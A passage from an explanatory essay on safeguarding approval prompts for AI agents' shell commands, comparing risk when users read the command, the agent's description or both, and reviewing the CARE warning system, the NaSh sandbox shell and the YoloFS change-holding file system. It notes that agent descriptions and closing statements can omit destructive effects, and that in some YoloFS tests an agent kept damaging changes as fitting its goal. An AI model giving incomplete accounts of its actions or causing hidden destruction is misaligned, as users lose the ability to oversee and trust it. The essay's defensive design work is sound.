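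Which argument is stronger depends on the reader's expertise. Suppose again that 0.5% of commands are harmful, and that an expert who reads only the command misses 40% of the harms while a beginner misses 95%. The table shows the remaining risk for each reader, assuming that someone who reads both the command and the description misses a harm only if neither reveals it, and that these two failures are independent.

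| What the user reads | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 0.20% | 0.48% |
| Description only, 30% miss rate | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Description only, 90% miss rate | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Both, 30% miss rate | 0.06% | 0.14% |
| Both, 90% miss rate | 0.18% | 0.43% |

A good description helps both the expert and the beginner, especially the beginner. A poor description more than doubles the expert's risk if it leads the expert to stop reading the command. For the beginner, a poor description is slightly better than none, unless it leads them to approve commands they would otherwise have asked someone about.

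The independence assumption is optimistic. If `npm test` erases a database, the expert can't tell that from the command, and a model that hasn't opened the settings file can't describe it. Reading both the command and the description would then be no better than reading one.

An approval prompt should probably show the full command first, followed by a description clearly labeled as the agent's own account. Experts can then check the command, and beginners still get an explanation. For common commands, hard-coded rules could add warnings that don't depend on the model, such as "deletes files in `/mnt/backup/`" whenever rsync runs with `--delete`.

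*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how well automatic warnings can work. The system breaks each command into its parts, looks up the program and its options, checks which paths the command touches, and compares it with known dangerous patterns. It passes only the doubtful cases to a language model. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless commands, it had an F1 of 0.86 and wrongly flagged 0.91% of the harmless ones, which implies that it missed about 24% of the dangerous ones.

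At that rate, if 50 of 10,000 commands were harmful, CARE would catch about 38 and miss 12. It would also flag about 91 harmless commands, so roughly 7 in 10 of its warnings would be false, and users might start to ignore them. The average check took about two milliseconds, so it would not slow anyone down.

Another approach is to show what a command did before making the changes permanent. *NaSh* (2025) proposes a shell that runs each command in a sandbox and lists the files it added, deleted or modified. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which routine-looking commands had hidden destructive effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them.

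This avoids much of the problem with descriptions, because the list comes from changes that happened. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, similarly advises users to trust observed evidence over an agent's closing statement. For `backup.sh`, the list would include every photograph that `--delete` removed, whatever the agent had said about the command. However, a long list itself needs a summary, and a summary written by a model can omit the photographs too.

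Holding back file changes also doesn't help with effects outside the computer. An email, a payment or an uploaded password can't be held in a folder for review, so the user still has to decide whether to approve them based on what the prompt shows.
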